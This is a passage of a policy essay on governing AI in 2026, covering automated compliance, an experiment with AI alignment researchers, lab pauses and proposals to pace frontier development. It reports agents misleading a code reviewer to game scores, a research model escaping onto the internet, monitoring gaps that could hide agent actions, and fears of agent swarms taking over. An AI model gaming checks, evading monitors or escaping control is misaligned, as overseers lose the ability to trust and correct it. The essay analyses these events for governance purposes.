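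Their shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), suggests that legislatures could pass rules now that take effect only once AI tools can reliably do the work of complying with them. O'Keefe and Frazier think AI could help with cybersecurity safeguards, benchmark tests and transparency reports. They also hope regulators would get better information, since companies often submit inaccurate or outdated data and many agencies lack the resources to pursue those companies. They concede that nobody knows when compliance costs will fall, so the difficult trade-offs remain for now.

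Some early evidence supports their prediction. An article in Network Law Review finds that the EU's AI Act mostly requires the kind of office work that language models can automate. It cites a Hamburg court's opinion on notices in which website owners forbid scraping, the automated copying of their content. Recognising these notices used to be burdensome, but language models can now do it. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, go further and argue that AI systems can obey the new rules at the necessary speed only if algorithms steer them throughout their life cycle. But they add that researchers have yet to specify how this would work.

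A delayed rule lets legislators finish bargaining before the rule is urgent. Its weakness is the trigger, as with the readiness test that European legislators rejected for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Companies that dislike the rule would gain by finding fault with the tools. A precise trigger would help, such as starting the rule 90 days after an independent test shows that a tool completes the required report below a set price and with fewer errors than specialists make.

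Such a trigger suits rules that require costly paperwork about modest risks. It is dangerous for rules about biological weapons, because a model might be able to help an attacker before any tool can reliably prepare a safety report. For that risk, companies should pay people to do the compliance work.

### The experiment with AI researchers

Many governance tasks resemble research, so it matters whether AI can do research that people can trust. In an August 2026 experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this by having AI agents look for ways to train ten alignment failures out of other models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). Alignment failures are behaviours that depart from what developers or users want, and these ten included deception, flattery, privacy violations and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers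 have ties to Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. A second model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned.

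The score rewarded broad improvement. If *b* is the model's original score on a benchmark and *s* its score after training, the method has closed a share

*c* = (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

of the gap to a perfect result. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

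On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Cost is the more impressive difference. At $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model use, while eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200. (The agents also needed chips, which this leaves out.)

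Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what a developer would do. They had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

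The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases were harmless resubmissions of the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the reported results came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The main limitation is that all ten failures already had good benchmarks. Agents have no benchmark to improve against when a failure is new, rare or appears only after days of independent work. Failures that take days to appear also require long experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. In that case, automating all research would widen the gap that people governing AI are trying to close.

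*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more insidious problem. Even if no AI sabotages anything, automated research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next model safe. Such errors are most likely in what the paper calls "fuzzy" tasks, where no clear test shows whether the answer is right.

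Officials should use AI more freely to find flaws than to certify safety. If an agent claims to have found a way past a safeguard, they can try it, but they have no comparably simple way to check a report that a model has no dangerous abilities.

### Depending on the companies under review

Governors usually get the best models late. In November, Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models while outside officials were still testing the previous generation. Governors could avoid depending on developers by running open-weight models on public computers, which UK AISI already has. But UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier. If time horizons double every four months, an open-weight model's time horizon would be about half or a third of the best model's.

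A company can also withdraw its model at any moment. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, an agency that had built its compliance checks on the model would have had to stop work or find a substitute immediately.

Using several models reduces this dependence, though it doesn't always improve accuracy. If two AI reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of flaws will get past both. If they learned from similar data and share the same blind spots, the figure could stay near 20%. Officials can test for this by planting known flaws in a set of reports and recording which ones each reviewer catches. They need people who can invent realistic flaws, so AI makes a small expert team more productive but can't replace it.

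### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals

Governments could slow AI development instead of speeding up governance. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

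The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They proposed no limit on the speed of development and made no promises on behalf of their employers. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for future coordination without changing the pace of development yet.

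In September, Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

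Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors did. The second, limits on the pace of progress, would require other frontier companies in democratic countries to take part, with government support. The third, a global arrangement, would also require China's participation and some way to verify compliance. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment, but he does not want to stop training.

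The year is more demanding than it sounds. If a critical capability is *L* months away at the present pace, delaying it by *G* months means dividing the pace by

(*L* + *G*)/*L*

If the critical capability is the one Amodei fears, *L* is 6 to 12 months. Developers would have to slow to between a half and a third of their present pace to gain one year, and to between a third and a fifth to gain two.

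On 30 November Amodei proposed a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Pacing the frontier would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

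### What the 2026 pauses stopped

By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed parts of their work voluntarily.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | smaller training runs; preparations for GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | the launch of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September |
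| Anthropic, from November | pre-training of its next model until January 2027; use of new models to improve later ones for 14 days | research with existing models; sales of its newest models |

Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian article on OpenAI's two-week August pause in model training over safety concerns, reports that the company expanded its monitoring of powerful models. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers. OpenAI says it restarted the large training run on 28 August.

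OpenAI paused its training of advanced models in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

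OpenAI's pauses evidently improved security, but they don't seem to have slowed frontier AI development much, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after resuming. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno.

According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, Anthropic has delayed pre-training by at least six weeks as part of new measures to slow AI development, and has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, and the delay applies to only one company.

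The 14-day wait has a smaller effect because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times faster, a wait of *w* days costs

*w*(1 − 1/*s*)

days of progress.

| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 20% faster | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

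The wait slows research more as AI contributes more to it, which is when Amodei most wants to slow development. Anthropic may also lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But neither a 14-day nor a 90-day wait would gain close to a year.

### Would rivals continue?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the dilemma AI companies face over whether to slow down. If competitors race ahead, a company that slows down loses customers without making the world much safer. If competitors slow down, a company can win the market by racing. Each company therefore has a reason to race, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. A law can solve this problem for the companies it covers.

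An American law would not bind foreign developers. If open-weight developers are four to six months behind and keep their speed, even the strictest American slowdown could delay a dangerous capability by at most four to six months. But followers would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models and need advanced chips. This is why Amodei combines pacing with tighter export controls on chips.

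Those controls make cooperation with China harder. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September is useful, but it does not limit anyone's AI training.

### Antitrust law and the companies' interests

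American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay stronger models could face similar objections. Amodei says only that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging".

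*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, outlines four ways to pause when a model fails a safety test. Developers could pause on their own under public pressure, agree to pause together, or hire a common auditor whose findings would require them all to pause. The law could also require each developer to test its models and pause if one fails. The collective agreement and the common auditor carry the greatest antitrust risk. A legal duty avoids that risk because competitors do not have to make an agreement with each other.

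Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors. Both are right that the leader has much to gain from a general slowdown, because it could preserve the company's position.

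However, self-interest doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of liability. Both positions could cost Anthropic money. Legislators can deal with the cartel problem by applying the limits only to companies at the frontier and setting the pace themselves. Their decision would then depend less on whether they trust Amodei.

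### The president and the benefits forgone

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The letter's signatories had asked his administration for help, so his refusal matters more than the companies' support. Congress could still pass a pacing law next year, but supporters would need a veto-proof majority.

Slower progress would also delay benefits. Amodei himself mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy as much value as AI's benefits create in *N* years. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 1/*N*, which is two percentage points if *N* is 50. The real threshold is probably lower, because hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for existing models during a slowdown.

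Others consider pacing too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's ideas but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He adds that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access Amodei promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

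### Verifying a slowdown

A government that orders a slowdown must be able to tell whether companies obey. Limiting computing power is the simplest option, because officials can count chips. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that better algorithms alone multiply effective computing power about threefold a year. Freezing the computing power used for training would therefore still leave more than 40% of the growth in effective computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale, unless a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed work on algorithms.

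A waiting period targets AI-driven research more directly, but compliance is harder to check. An agent that fixes a bug in training software may be helping safety researchers, capability researchers or both. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that its preferred policy would require auditors to recognise the interactions in which AI is automating AI research.

This would take many people. Suppose one in 1,000 sessions breaks the rule, and a monitoring program catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of permitted sessions. For every million sessions, it would raise about 10,900 alarms, of which only 900, or 8%, would be correct. At 15 minutes per alarm, a developer whose agents ran a million sessions a week would need about 80 full-time reviewers. AI could do the first round of checking, but governors would then have to decide whether to trust it in the most important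 cases.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk instead of activity. Its example is a rule that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) per month. Over a year, that limit would allow a risk of up to 11% (1 − 0.99^12), which few voters would accept. A much lower limit would be more sensible but even harder to verify, because no evaluator can yet distinguish a monthly risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%.

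### Using the time

A response to the letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* lists practical steps to take during a slowdown, including better interpretability (methods for understanding what happens inside a model), more automated alignment research, and enough independent auditors to practise overseeing AI companies. In a year, people working on AI governance could build two successive cyber ranges as demanding as Zero Energy, since one took five months. They could also write licensing rules for private evaluators and start testing them on real models. At the usual pace, they could not complete an international standard even in two years.

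More time does not guarantee that governance will progress. European governments had two years' notice of the AI Act's high-risk duties and were not ready. The AI Office took about as long to reach its planned initial size, and two years is the longest delay Amodei hopes to gain. Governments that want to use a slowdown well should recruit their testers before it begins.
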